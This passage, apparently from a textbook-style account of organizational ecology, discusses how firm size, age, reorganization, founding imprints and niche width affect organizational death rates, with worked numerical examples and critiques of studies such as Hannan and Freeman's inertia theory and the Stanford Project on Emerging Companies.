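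Small firms also suffer more from ordinary bad luck. Suppose that each customer has a 10 percent chance of leaving each year, and that a firm fails if it loses more than a quarter of its customers in a year. A firm with four customers fails if two or more leave, and the chance of that is about 5 percent. A firm with forty fails only if eleven or more leave, and the chance is about 0.15 percent. These figures assume that customers decide independently. Size offers less protection in a recession, when many customers leave at once.

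Organizations that die in the United States are usually small. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026), 284,000 establishments with 809,000 jobs died in the first quarter of 2025. They accounted for about 3 percent of the 9.5 million establishments in the data, but only about 0.6 percent of the jobs. They had about three workers on average, compared with about fourteen for all establishments.

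Poleg, in *Factory Closures Are Concentrated Among Small and Young Establishments*, finds a similar concentration in American manufacturing, where the smallest establishments accounted for 77.1 percent of closures in 2025. The smallest size class may also contain most of the establishments, so this share doesn't show that they closed at a higher rate. Poleg also finds that young establishments closed at about 3.9 times the rate of those at least ten years old.

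Small size can also be a symptom of failure. A restaurant that is losing money may lay off half its staff before it closes, so its last recorded size is partly a result of its financial trouble. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring size a few years before death, but a long decline may have begun even earlier.

### Separating age from size

Because most new organizations are small, the liability of newness could really be a liability of smallness. The Oregon Employment Department's *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments* reports that 11 percent of American establishments were less than a year old in March 2025 but employed only 3 percent of private-sector workers. Establishments that opened before March 1993 made up 14 percent of the total and employed 38 percent of workers, so they were roughly ten times as large on average as the new ones.

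Differences this large can reverse the apparent effect of age. Suppose that small firms have a yearly death rate of 20 percent when young and 24 percent when old, while large firms have rates of 5 and 8 percent. Aging makes both groups more likely to die. But if 90 percent of young firms are small and only 30 percent of old ones are, the average death rate is 18.5 percent among the young and 12.8 percent among the old. A researcher who ignored size would wrongly infer a liability of newness.

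Controlling for size at founding does not separate the effects of age and size, since surviving firms have often grown. Researchers need to know each organization's size in every year, and many early studies lacked this information. David Barron, Elizabeth West and Michael Hannan had yearly sizes for credit unions, which are savings and loan cooperatives, in New York City between 1914 and 1990. In their 1994 article, they found that small credit unions were more likely to fail than large ones, as expected. But among credit unions of the same size, older ones were more likely to fail.

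This result is hard to reconcile with Theorem 3, at least if the theorem is about age itself. A defender could reply that reliability helps an organization survive partly by earning customers' trust, which lets it grow. Controlling for size would then remove part of the effect that the theory describes. Even so, a small credit union that has existed for forty years should have had time to develop routines, and Theorem 3 does not explain why it would be in more danger than a new one of the same size. It may be small because it has been doing badly for decades.

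### How death rates can fall without learning

Even with good data on size, researchers may have no record of other differences between organizations, such as location or the founders' talent. These differences can make the average death rate fall with age, as in the earlier example of inert and less inert organizations. Singh and Lumsden note that Hannan allowed for such unobserved differences and still found that death rates declined with age. These corrections help, but they depend on assumptions about how the unobserved differences are distributed, which researchers cannot check directly.

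Levinthal proposed another explanation in 1991, in which organizations can start out identical. Each has a stock of capital that rises and falls by chance, in what is called a random walk, and the organization dies when the stock reaches zero. Capital can include reputation and goodwill as well as money.

Suppose every firm starts with two units of capital and dies when it has none left. Each year it has a one-in-four chance of gaining a unit, a one-in-four chance of losing one and an even chance of staying where it is. No firm can die in the first year, because none can lose two units that quickly. The death rate is 6.3 percent in the second year and peaks at 6.7 percent in the third, then falls to about 3.8 percent in the tenth year and 2.2 percent in the twentieth. So chance alone can produce an initial period without deaths, an early peak and a long decline. If the firms start with four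 units, the death rate peaks in the twelfth year, at only 1.6 percent.

The survivors in this model are no more skilled than the firms that died, but they are safer, because most have accumulated enough capital to survive the next few bad years. In an explanation based on hidden differences, by contrast, each firm's death rate stays the same throughout its life. The random walk model also predicts that two firms with the same capital have the same chance of dying, whatever their ages. If size is a reasonable measure of capital, the New York credit unions contradict this prediction, because older ones died at a higher rate than younger ones of the same size. The random walk may still explain much of the early decline in death rates, but something else must make old organizations more fragile.

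### Obsolescence and senescence

Obsolescence and senescence could both make organizations more likely to die as they age. Obsolescence occurs when an organization remains suited to the conditions in which it began after those conditions have disappeared. Senescence occurs when an organization works less well because of things it has accumulated, such as rules that nobody dares to remove and committees that no longer serve a purpose. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) mentions stagnant relationships with customers and suppliers as another part of senescence.

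To tell obsolescence from senescence, researchers would have to compare stable and changing environments. Senescence should raise the death rate in both, but obsolescence should raise it only where tastes, technology or laws have changed. This comparison is difficult because few industries stay the same long enough for an organization to grow old.

Obsolescence is consistent with inertia theory. If Theorem 2 is correct, old organizations find it harder to change their core, and a large enough change in the environment should eventually make this inertia a disadvantage. Theorem 3 would then hold only while the gains from reliability exceed the losses from a worsening fit with the environment. Makeham's formula cannot describe the later stage, because the death rate it gives never rises with age.

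In 1998, Hannan used formal logic to work out which assumptions lead to which pattern of death rates by age. For example, an initial endowment that runs out can produce a liability of adolescence, while growing capabilities produce a liability of newness and a drifting environment produces obsolescence. In 2011, Gaël Le Mens, Hannan and László Pólos connected these ideas with capital accumulation, in a model where an organization's performance affects the growth of its capital and its stock of capital affects its chance of dying. An old firm can therefore lose its fit with the market and still survive for years on what it earned earlier. Its death rate may be low during those years even though its prospects are getting worse.

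### Companies on the stock market

Among listed companies, age seems to make much less difference. Daepp and colleagues studied more than 25,000 companies listed in North America between 1950 and 2009 and found that, across business sectors, the death rate stayed roughly constant as companies aged. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in Compustat, a commercial database of company accounts, and as dead when it stopped reporting them.

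If the death rate *λ* is constant, the half-life of a cohort, the time in which half of it dies, is 0.69/*λ*. Daepp and colleagues first estimated a half-life of about seven years, using only companies that both appeared and disappeared during the period. This was too short because it left out companies still alive at the end. Including them gave estimates from about 10.5 to 12 years, the longest of which corresponds to a death rate of 0.058 a year. By comparison, new American establishments have a half-life of about five years.

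Part of the explanation is that listed companies are rarely new. Most had survived for some time before they sold shares to the public, so the data omit the early deaths that concerned Stinchcombe. In Makeham's formula, the extra risk *b* has mostly faded by then, leaving mainly *a*. The rates are also similar. Rim's survival figures imply that about 5 percent of American businesses between ten and twenty years old close each year. Listing also brings in money, which may explain why Daepp and colleagues found slightly fewer deaths in the first few years than a constant rate would produce. They also found that companies larger at birth tended to last longer.

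The deaths also differ in kind, with mergers and acquisitions accounting for 45.1 percent of them and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8 percent. A young company may attract a buyer because it has a promising product, and an old one because it owns valuable land. The risk of acquisition could therefore stay constant as companies age even if the risk of failure did not. Daepp and colleagues separated mergers from other deaths to check this and found a roughly constant rate for each. But the other deaths include companies that left the stock market but continued as private companies, so this result does not show that the risk of business failure is constant.

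The death rate may not be quite constant either. One of the curves that Daepp and colleagues fitted levels off when 92.5 percent of companies have died, whereas under a constant death rate all of them would eventually die. That curve implies a yearly death rate of about 6.8 percent at the start, 5.5 percent after twenty years and 4.2 percent after thirty, a much slower decline than among new establishments.

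Very old companies are harder to reconcile with a constant death rate. Daepp and colleagues calculate that if 100 million companies had a constant death rate of 0.1 a year, about 4,500 would reach the age of 100 and none would reach 200. They acknowledge that this seems to conflict with the existence of companies several centuries old, especially in Japan and Europe. But with their other estimate of the rate, 0.058, about 900 companies would reach 200. Neither rate can plausibly explain a company like Kongo Gumi, a Japanese temple builder founded in 578 that went into liquidation only in 2006. A company that lasts that long must have had a death rate far below the average for most of its life.

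## What happens when an organization changes its core

A company that has lasted a century has long outlived the liability of newness, but Hannan and Freeman thought that it could bring the danger back by reorganizing. The second half of their 1984 argument deals with attempts to change core features, such as an organization's goals or its core technology. It adds four assumptions and two theorems:

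- **Assumption 6.** Attempting to reorganize lowers the reliability of performance.
- **Theorem 4.** Attempts at reorganization therefore raise death rates.
- **Assumption 8.** Reorganization produces a liability of newness.
- **Assumption 9.** The death rate rises with the length of the reorganization.
- **Assumption 10.** Complex organizations take longer to reorganize.
- **Theorem 5.** Complexity therefore raises the risk of dying from a reorganization.

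Theorem 4 combines Assumption 6 with the earlier assumption that selection favors reliability. Suppose a hospital transfers control from its doctors to professional managers. For some months nobody is sure who can approve a purchase, and some of the best doctors leave. Patients notice the delays whether or not the new arrangement is good. The theorem covers attempts at change, so it applies even if the hospital gives up halfway and returns control to the doctors.

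Large organizations are more inert, so they should attempt core changes less often, but they also have more resources to survive the disruption. Hannan and Freeman suspected that small organizations attempt such changes more often and die more often in the process.

### Resetting the clock

According to Assumption 8, a reorganized hospital resembles a new one. Its staff must learn new roles, and outsiders must decide again whether to trust it. Reorganization therefore raises an organization's death rate toward that of a new organization, after which the rate starts to fall again.

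On the Makeham curve that fits new American establishments, a complete reset would more than quadruple the death rate of a ten-year-old organization but raise that of a one-year-old by only about a third. Old organizations have more to lose because they have accumulated more routines and trust. In practice, the reset is probably partial, since a reorganized firm usually keeps its buildings, cash and some of its customers.

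Reorganizing can still be worth the risk. Suppose demand for a firm's product has declined, and the firm's death rate is 0.12 a year if it carries on as before. If it reorganizes, its death rate jumps to 0.25 and then follows the curve for new establishments.

| Years after the decision | Death rate of reorganized firms | Reorganized firms still alive | Unchanged firms still alive |
|---|---|---|---|
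| 0 | 0.250 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.191 | 80% | 89% |
| 3 | 0.120 | 59% | 70% |
| 5 | 0.085 | 49% | 55% |
| 10 | 0.056 | 35% | 30% |
| 20 | 0.050 | 21% | 9% |

After three years, the reorganized firms that survive have a lower death rate than the unchanged ones. But so many die early that the reorganized group does not have more survivors until about seven and a half years after the decision. A researcher would conclude from five years of data that reorganizing shortens a firm's life, but from twenty years of data that it lengthens it. If the unchanged firms had a death rate below 0.05, the reorganized group would never have more survivors.

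Theorem 4 is compatible with successful adaptation because it concerns the risk an organization takes when it tries to change. Managers who understand that risk may still accept it because their present course is worse.

### How one change forces others

Under Assumptions 9 and 10, the danger depends on how long the reorganization lasts. Hannan and Freeman used "complexity" to mean the pattern of links among an organization's units. If each shop in a chain buys its own stock, one shop can change its suppliers without consulting the others, but if the shops share a warehouse, the same change affects deliveries to all of them.

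*Cascading Organizational Change* (Hannan, Pólos and Carroll, 2003) turns this idea into a formal model. It treats an organization's formal structure as a set of rules, such as those for authority, accounting and pay. When one unit changes its rules, previously acceptable arrangements in the units subordinate to it may violate the new ones. Each affected unit looks for a simple adjustment that removes the conflict. That adjustment may create conflicts further down, and the process continues until every unit complies.

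One example is the reorganization of General Motors in 1920, which gave the company its decentralized structure. The plan did not settle exactly which decisions the divisions would keep and which the center would coordinate. Alfred Sloan, a company executive, later described how managers then had to change product policy, financial policy and the means of coordination to fit the new structure.

The length of such a cascade depends on the intricacy of the connections between units and on viscosity, the time a unit typically takes to bring its arrangements into line. Suppose a head office oversees three divisions, each with three departments, and a change in one unit has a 50 percent chance of forcing a change in each unit directly below it. A change at the head office then forces changes in an average of 3.75 other units, compared with 1.5 for a change in a division and none for a change in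 a department. If each adjustment takes four months, the change at the head office creates an average of 15 months of adjustment in total, though some units can adjust at the same time. If the chance of forcing a change rises to 80 percent, the total rises to about 33 months.

Reorganization is dangerous in this model because units miss more opportunities while they are reorganizing. Suppose that each unit has one opportunity a month, and that it misses 20 percent of them normally and 60 percent while it is reorganizing. The organization then misses six more opportunities than usual over the 15 months of adjustment, and about 13 more over the 33 months. Missed opportunities leave it with fewer resources, which raises its death rate. Hannan and colleagues prove that the expected harm from a change in structure increases with both intricacy and viscosity.

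The model implies part of what the 1984 theory assumed. An earlier version of the model, in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I* (Hannan, Polos and Carroll 2002), includes a theorem that an organization's chance of death rises with the time it spends reorganizing, which is close to Assumption 9. The model also provides a different way to decide which features belong to the core. By 2003, Hannan and colleagues had come to consider the fixed list of four core features unfounded, and they noted that researchers had classed a very wide variety of features as core. In the cascade model, a change matters to the extent that it forces other changes, so a new accounting rule could be more dangerous than a new line of products if it forces more of them.

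The model leaves out other sources of delay, including office politics, moral attachment to old arrangements and what members learn during the change. It also does not cover whether the original change was a good idea.

### The process and the content of change

William Barnett and Glenn Carroll reviewed research on organizational change in 1995. They distinguished the process of a change (how it happens) from its content (what is different afterward). The process affects survival by disrupting the organization. The content can help or hurt survival, depending on whether the new structure suits the environment better than the old one did.

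A simple formula shows how the two combine. If *r* is the death rate that an organization would have had without changing, its death rate *s* years after a change is

*r* × *C* × *P*(*s*)

where *C* is the content effect and *P*(*s*) is the process effect, which starts above 1 and falls toward 1 as the disruption fades. With *C* = 0.7 and an initial *P* of 2, the change first raises the death rate by 40 percent and eventually lowers it by 30 percent. A study that records only whether each organization has ever changed will find some average of these figures, which may be close to no effect at all.

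Researchers can separate the two effects by using organizations that had the new structure from the start. Suppose some weekly newspapers become dailies. Researchers can estimate the content effect by comparing weeklies with papers founded as dailies. They can estimate the process effect by comparing the converted papers with those founded as dailies, provided the two groups are otherwise similar.

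### Four early tests

Jitendra Singh, Robert House and David Tucker published the first test of Hannan and Freeman's Theorem 4 in 1986, using Toronto's voluntary social service organizations. Kelly and Amburgey report that organizations that changed their sponsor or service area were more likely to fail afterward, as the theory predicts. Changes in goals and structure had no such effect, although the theory treats goals as the most dangerous feature to change. Organizations that replaced their chief executive, a peripheral change, were less likely to fail. In 1990, Singh and Lumsden still described research on organizational change as just beginning to appear.

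In a study of 136 American airlines between 1962 and 1985, Kelly and Amburgey found that no type of core change made an airline significantly more or less likely to fail. They counted an airline as changing its core if it switched between carrying one product, such as passengers or mail, and carrying several, or if it bought subsidiaries to diversify or sold off its subsidiaries. Larger airlines, however, were significantly less likely to fail.

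This result counts against the theory, but not strongly. The airlines made only 89 such changes in 23 years, and the rarest kind happened ten times, so the study could have missed a sizable effect. Kelly and Amburgey also used a running total of past changes to test whether each additional change permanently raised the risk of failure. That is a poor way to detect a danger that fades after a few years, as it should after a reset.

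In 1993, Amburgey, Kelly and William Barnett studied 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years. They included the time since each paper's last change in their analysis, which allowed the estimated danger to fade. A newspaper's death rate rose immediately after a change and then declined, much as the idea of a reset clock implies. The effect also depended on when in a newspaper's life the change came.

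The Finnish study also found that a newspaper that had just made one kind of change was more likely to make the same kind again, though this tendency weakened with time. Kelly and Amburgey had found similar momentum among airlines for all four strategic changes they studied. Such momentum suggests that these organizations had developed routines for change, but it can also be dangerous. If a firm on the curve above resets its clock every two years, its death rate never falls below about 0.15, and it has a 14 percent chance of surviving ten years, compared with 35 percent after a single reset.

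The clearest case of change that helped comes from Heather Haveman's study of California savings and loan associations. These associations took deposits and lent the money as long-term mortgages, mostly at fixed rates. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, many had to pay depositors more than they earned on old loans, while new laws allowed them to enter other businesses. Kelly and Amburgey report that, in Haveman's 1990 results, three of eight core changes raised the probability of failure and five had no detectable effect. But in a 1992 article covering 1977 to 1987, Haveman concluded that change could improve financial performance and survival if it responded to a drastic shift in the environment and built on what the association already knew how to do.

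In Barnett and Carroll's terms, a good content effect can outweigh a bad process effect. This is most likely where the old business has become dangerous, as mortgage lending had in California. Existing skills should also shorten the disruption, since staff who have spent years judging home loans have less to learn about property lending than about credit cards.

Later research has examined the process effect more directly. *Shifting Gears, Shifting Niches*, a study of American car makers from 1885 to 1981, found general support for the prediction that the process of changing the core raises the death rate. Hannan and colleagues judge that research on core change generally supports the basic insights of inertia theory, but they are not neutral, since Hannan helped create the theory. Singh (2006), in *Ecology, Strategy and Organizational Change*, is more critical. He distinguishes a strong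 selection view, roughly that organizations can hardly change at all, from a weak one that allows for both selection and adaptation, and finds empirical support only for the weak view.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. There is fairly good evidence that changing the core is disruptive, but much weaker evidence that organizations that change their core are worse off in the long run, and in California some were better off. Averaging the results would not help much, because the studies define core change so differently.

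### Troubled organizations try to change

Organizations often reorganize because they are already failing, which seriously weakens even the evidence for disruption. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 firms are in trouble, with a death rate of 0.30, and the other 800 are healthy, with a rate of 0.05. Half of the troubled firms and a tenth of the healthy ones reorganize, which doesn't change any firm's death rate. The 180 firms that reorganized still start with an average death rate of 0.19, compared with 0.08 for the rest.

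The gap also shrinks with time, because the troubled firms die first. After ten years, the average death rate is about 0.07 among the survivors that reorganized and 0.05 among the others. So the pattern in the Finnish newspapers, a jump in the death rate followed by a decline, could appear even if reorganizing did no harm. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing organizations with similar finances before the change, but old directories of newspapers rarely contain financial accounts.

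Missing records can bias the results in the opposite direction. A weekly that runs out of money halfway through its conversion to a daily will probably appear in a directory as a weekly that closed. Theorem 4 is about attempted changes, but most sources record only completed ones, so some deaths caused by reorganization are counted among the organizations that never changed.

Changes imposed from outside would be a better test, because the organizations would not have chosen them in response to their own difficulties. If one province required all its charities to adopt a new form of governance and a similar province did not, researchers could compare death rates in the two, counting charities that closed before they finished reorganizing.

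## How conditions at founding persist

If changing the core is dangerous, most organizations are likely to keep the core they started with, which would reflect the period when they were founded. Stinchcombe described this pattern across whole industries in the 1965 essay that also described the liability of newness. Later researchers called the process imprinting, a term from the study of young birds, which form a lasting attachment to whatever they follow soon after hatching.

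### Industries that keep the structure of their era

One of Stinchcombe's examples is urban construction. *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (2010), a reprinted part of the essay, traces the industry's structure to European cities before the industrial revolution. Builders there already relied on specialized craftsmen, a subcontractor for each craft, and a contract with the customer. This arrangement needed dense settlement, courts that enforced contracts, workers who could change employers, and guilds that trained people outside their families. Farming societies usually lacked these conditions. The structure has outlived the guilds, and separate carpenters, plumbers and electricians still build houses today.

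American college fraternities arose mainly in three waves. The first came in the 1840s, as Northern liberal arts colleges became more secular, and the second came in the South in the late 1860s. Black, Catholic and Jewish students founded the fraternities of the third wave, which opposed discrimination, between 1900 and 1920. Stinchcombe argued that fraternities still had the characteristic features of their wave decades later. He found a similar pattern in the American labor force. Industries that existed before factories, such as farming and retailing, still used unpaid family workers in the mid-twentieth century, while later industries used hardly any.

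Stinchcombe (2000 reprint), in *Social structure and organizations*, defines social structure as any stable characteristic of society outside the organization, including laws, groups and population. Talking About Organizations' *Social Structure & Organizations* lists the conditions that he thought made new forms differ from older ones: the economy and technology of the time, the elites who control essential resources, and the labor market. For example, nobody could have staffed an industrial research laboratory before universities trained chemists.

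These conditions explain why forms differ at the start, but not why they stay different. Stinchcombe gave three reasons for that:

- **Efficiency.** The original structure may still be the best way to do the work.
- **Tradition and vested interests.** Members come to see the structure as right, and those who benefit from it defend it. A plumbers' union, for example, has good reason to oppose a builder who trains general workers to fit pipes.
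- **Lack of competition.** An organization without better-organized rivals can survive with an inferior structure.

History matters much less if an industry keeps its structure only because that structure is efficient. Builders may use subcontractors simply because each house is a separate job on a different site, in which case they would do the same if the industry began today. Stinchcombe thought that efficiency and tradition had both preserved subcontracting.

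In a 2013 review, Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik defined imprinting in three parts. An organization passes through a short sensitive period when it is unusually open to outside influence. During that period it takes on features that reflect its environment, and those features persist even after the environment changes significantly.

An organization's sensitive period can come after its founding. Carl Zeiss founded his optical workshop in Jena in 1846, but the physicist Ernst Abbe joined only in 1866. By 1872, Abbe had developed a theory that let the firm design microscopes by calculation instead of trial and error, and the firm organized its product development around this method. In 1945 the firm lost its patent documents and technical drawings, and the US Army took 77 of its most important staff to western Germany. There they started a new firm and recreated much of the old structure,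 so their habits and knowledge must have preserved it.

Allowing for later sensitive periods makes the definition more realistic but harder to test, because a researcher who finds a lasting feature from an organization's twentieth year can always call that year sensitive. To avoid this circularity, the researcher has to identify the period by something other than its lasting effects, such as a change of owner or technology.

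### Founders' models in Silicon Valley

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies studied imprinting in California technology firms that had at least ten employees and, with a few exceptions, were no more than ten years old. Interviewers asked founders whether they had started the company with an organizational model in mind, and asked the current chief executive about the present model. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) report in *Labor Pains* that the answers varied in three respects: what would attach employees to the firm, how the firm would select them, and how it would control their work. Five of the 36 possible combinations stood out as common and coherent.

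The table combines these five models with counts from Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*.

| Model | Attachment through | Selection for | Control through | Firms founded on it | Firms that still had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills | Peers and culture | 49 | 25 |
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional norms | 13 | 6 |
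| Commitment | Emotional ties to the firm | Cultural fit | Peers and culture | 11 | 7 |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Skills | Formal procedures | 8 | 5 |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct oversight | 5 | 3 |
| None of these | Varied | Varied | Varied | 70 | 48 |

The founder's and the chief executive's answers fell into the same category at 94 of the 156 firms, or 60 percent. About 46 firms would have matched by chance, so the founder's model was clearly related to the later one. But of the 86 firms that began with one of the five models, only 46 still had it, although the typical firm was about six years old. This persistence is weak compared with that of an industry that has kept its structure since before the industrial revolution.

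Much of the persistence also depended on the founder staying. Among firms where a founder was still chief executive, 64 percent had the same model in all three respects, compared with 24 percent of firms where someone else had taken over. In some of the founder-led firms, the same person may have answered both questions. Imprinting requires the organization to keep a feature without depending on one person's views, so a founder keeping the same opinions for six years is not evidence of it.

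What the firms did is better evidence. Baron and colleagues report that the founder's original model predicted how heavily a firm relied on managers and administrators at the time of the interviews, while the current chief executive's model did not. A new chief executive can announce a new philosophy in a week, but the existing jobs, procedures and staff remain. The result also makes it less likely that founders had adjusted their memories to fit the present. If they had, the current chief executive's answers should have predicted the present at least as well. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan 1996), an earlier paper from the project, examined how founders' models shaped the later development of personnel management in 100 of the firms.

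The 2001 study also found that changing the founder's model increased employee turnover, which in turn hurt the firm's later performance. It used turnover records from 101 firms for 1991 to 1995, when an average of 13 percent of employees left each year. At that rate, 57 percent of an original group of employees would remain after four years, compared with 30 percent if turnover doubled.

The extra departures seem to have come mainly from the longest-serving employees. Baron and colleagues had considered that recent recruits might leave instead, because they had joined a firm known for one model and found another. The result suggests that early employees saw the founder's model as part of the bargain they had made. If so, they had a vested interest in it, as we would expect from Stinchcombe's account. However, the researchers did not know exactly when each firm changed its model, so some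 firms may have changed it because people were already leaving.

### How imprinting and selection work together

Selection requires lasting differences between firms, and imprinting is one source of them. Firms that enter the same industry in the same year with different employment models may keep those models long enough for differences in their death rates to change how common each model is.

The Stanford firms may be an example. By June 2001, 28 of the 154 firms in the survival analysis had failed, but none of those founded on the commitment model had. Hannan and colleagues describe this as a strong effect, but with so few commitment firms, it could also be luck. If every firm had the same 18 percent chance of failing, a group of eleven would have no failures about one time in nine.

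Selection can also make imprints look more durable than they are. In the same study, firms that changed the founder's model failed at about three times the rate of those that kept it. Suppose that 100 of 200 firms abandon their founder's model early and then fail at a rate of 0.06 a year, while the other 100 keep it and fail at a rate of 0.02. After twenty years, about 30 of the first group and 67 of the second survive. About 69 percent of the survivors then have the original model, even though only half of the 200 firms kept it.

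Imprinting can also preserve features that have stopped being useful. Suppose half the firms in an industry have an outdated pay system that raises their yearly death rate from 0.050 to 0.055. If no firm changes its system and no new firms enter, the share of firms with the outdated system falls only from 50 to 44 percent in fifty years. Replacing the system may not help a firm survive either. If the change carries a one-time 10 percent risk of killing the firm, then for the next 21 years the firm is less likely to have survived than if it had kept the old system.

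### Imprint, usefulness or early death

The Zeiss case is weak evidence of imprinting for the same reason the construction industry is. Calculation was still a good way to design a microscope in 1945, so sensible managers might have organized the new firm around it whatever its history. Researchers can test this explanation by looking at new firms in the same market. If the new firms choose a different structure, the old firms' structure probably owes something to their past. If they choose the same structure, it may be efficient, or they may be copying established firms.

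A stronger test uses a feature that has outlasted its original cause. In a 2003 study of American cities, Marquis examined the ties formed when one person sits on the boards of two companies. Before air travel, directors could not easily attend meetings in distant cities. Cities whose business communities developed before then still had more local ties than those that developed later. Directors everywhere could now fly, so current travel conditions cannot explain the difference, but older cities may differ in other ways that encourage local ties.

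Another possible explanation is that other kinds of firms died sooner. Suppose that half of the firms founded in 1920 and half of those founded in 1960 use craft methods. In both groups, craft firms die at a rate of 0.03 a year and the others at 0.06. In 1970, craft firms make up 82 percent of the survivors from 1920 but only 57 percent of those from 1960. The older firms seem to come from a time when founders favored craft methods, although founders chose them equally often in both years. Researchers could detect this mistake only with records of what each firm was like at its founding, including the firms that later died.

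Even with complete records, comparing founding cohorts (groups of organizations founded in the same period) does not isolate the effect of founding year. In 1970, a firm founded in 1920 is also older than one founded in 1960. Comparing both at age ten removes the age difference, but then one is observed in 1930 and the other in 1970. Founding year always equals the current year minus age, so dates alone cannot separate the effects of all three. Researchers need to measure the founding condition itself, such as the founder's model or the state of the market.

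Carroll and Hannan (1989) found that organizations founded amid many competitors tended to have higher death rates throughout their lives. The early death of weak organizations should, if anything, lower later death rates, because the survivors would be tougher. The finding is therefore better evidence of a lasting founding effect than a resemblance between old organizations and the era in which they were founded.

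### How imprints fade

Many of the Stanford firms moved from their founders' models to bureaucracy. Only eight founders had described a bureaucratic model, but 26 of the later chief executives did. Twelve of those 26 firms had started with the engineering model and none with the commitment model. Baron and colleagues had expected firms to move more easily from the engineering model, since it has more in common with bureaucracy. A firm's founding model can therefore influence which model replaces it. However, the numbers are small, and only eleven firms had started with the commitment model.

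Leaders can also reinterpret an imprint without openly rejecting it. Sinha and colleagues (2020) described how the Gallagher Group, a New Zealand company that began with electric fences, used stories about its history to change the priority and meaning of its founding principles. Employees who value the company's past may accept a change more readily if it seems to continue that past.

Ruef (2002), in *Unpacking the Liability of Aging*, looked for fading in a broader set of businesses. He surveyed entrepreneurs who had earned a business degree from one program in the western United States and founded firms between 1945 and 1999. Of the 766 replies, 533 were complete enough to analyze. The founders rated how much their competitive environment had changed and how much their firm had changed its goals, personnel structure and products. Ruef divided the first rating by the second to measure how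 far each firm lagged behind its environment.

About a third of the firms lagged, and those that lagged more were more likely to dissolve, go bankrupt or be bought. This fits the idea that an imprint becomes a disadvantage when conditions change. But Ruef found no significant relationship between age and lag, whereas older businesses should have lagged more if imprints generally persisted. Older businesses were also more likely to have made major changes to their goals, personnel structure and products, and he found no evidence that these changes made them more likely to close or be sold.

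Ruef's results suggest that many founders' choices do not last, but the founders supplied the ratings themselves, and those whose firms had failed may have been more inclined to blame outside changes. Selection could also hide a growing lag. If the firms that fall furthest behind close first, most of the surviving old firms will be those that kept up, even if the typical firm falls further behind every year until it closes. To test for this, researchers would have to measure the lag of the same firms repeatedly, including those that later close.

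## When selection favors specialists, generalists or fewer competitors

A firm that changes more slowly than its environment is in less danger if it can survive in a wide range of conditions. Ecologists call that range its niche. A specialist, such as an oyster bar, has a narrow niche, while a generalist, such as a diner with a twelve-page menu, has a wide one. In 1977 Hannan and Freeman asked when selection favors each, and they took much of their answer from the biologist Richard Levins.

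### What a wide niche costs

The diner has to stock ingredients that few guests order, and its cooks will never open oysters as fast as people who do nothing else. But it can still attract customers when oysters go out of fashion. Whether that protection outweighs the disadvantages depends on how demand varies.

Suppose half of all months are good for oysters and half are bad. The table gives each restaurant's monthly profit in thousands of dollars.

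| | Good month | Bad month | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, large swings in demand | +10 | −6 | +2 |
| Specialist, small swings in demand | +5 | −1 | +2 |
| Generalist, in either case | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Each restaurant has a reserve of $24,000, its owner withdraws anything above that, and it closes when the reserve is gone. If good and bad months alternate, the specialist never loses more than $6,000 before business recovers, and it earns twice as much as the generalist. If the swings are large and six bad months come in a row, the specialist closes after the fourth. If the swings are small, six bad months cost it only $6,000 in total. The generalist therefore does better only when the swings are both large and long.

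The frequency of long bad spells also matters. If ordinary misfortunes give the specialist a yearly death rate of 0.02 and the generalist, with its lower profits, a rate of 0.05, a fatal spell once in fifty years raises the specialist's rate to about 0.04. That is still below the generalist's rate, but a fatal spell once in ten years would raise the specialist's to about 0.12.

Ecologists call an environment with many short variations fine-grained and one with a few long variations coarse-grained. In niche-width theory, specialists can survive even violent swings if each one is brief. Singh and Lumsden contrast this prediction with the usual view among organization theorists, who expected generalists to do better wherever conditions varied a lot, because diversified organizations spread their risk. The prediction holds only if conditions differ by more than an organization can comfortably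 tolerate. If the same kitchen and cooks could serve oysters and pancakes equally well, a generalist restaurant would lose nothing by offering both and would have the advantage everywhere.

### The restaurant study

Freeman and Hannan (1983), in *Niche width and the dynamics of organizational populations*, tested these predictions on restaurants in 18 Californian cities, chosen to differ in how much demand varied and in what pattern. They classified a restaurant as a specialist if it had a short menu built around one type of food, and as a generalist if its menu was longer and more varied. They then compared death rates across cities.

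In coarse-grained settings the results strongly supported the theory, with generalists surviving better where demand varied widely. Support was weak in fine-grained settings, where the theory predicted that specialists would do better at every level of variability. The weak result matters more because fine-grained settings were where the theory's predictions differed from the usual view. The usual view, that spreading risk helps organizations survive, already implied that generalists would do well in places with long, deep slumps.

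Singh and Lumsden report that Scott Herriott raised a different problem in 1987. He argued that under large, long-lasting swings the theory should favor an organization made up of several specialists, such as a company that owns an oyster bar and a pancake house. Freeman and Hannan replied that restaurants, unlike multinational conglomerates, are simple organizations and are unlikely to take this form. If so, Herriott's objection doesn't undermine the restaurant results, but those results may not apply to large firms with many divisions.

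The study also covered only deaths, the limitation that Carroll criticized in the 1977 theory, so it could not show which form would become more common. Suppose founders open 30 specialist restaurants a year, which die at a yearly rate of 0.20, and ten generalist restaurants a year, which die at half that rate. The numbers would settle at 150 specialists and 100 generalists, even though specialists die twice as fast. Founders may favor a form that soon fails because they don't know the death rates or can afford only a small place with a short menu, although Freeman and Hannan had thought it hard to imagine that entrepreneurs would be "so perverse."

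### How large generalists leave room for small specialists

Niche-width theory compares organizations by how well they cope with their environment and mostly leaves out what their rivals do. Carroll's 1985 model of resource partitioning starts with the rivals. It applies to markets where large producers have lower costs and most customers want something similar, while a minority want something else.

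Size can be a strong advantage, as it is in American winemaking. Swaminathan (2001), in *Resource Partitioning and the Evolution of Specialist Organizations*, cites an estimate that a case costing $100 to produce at a winery making 5,000 cases would cost $73 at one making 100,000 and $41 at one making three million. Large producers therefore compete for the center of the market, where they can sell the most, and the somewhat smaller ones among them tend to fail or sell out.

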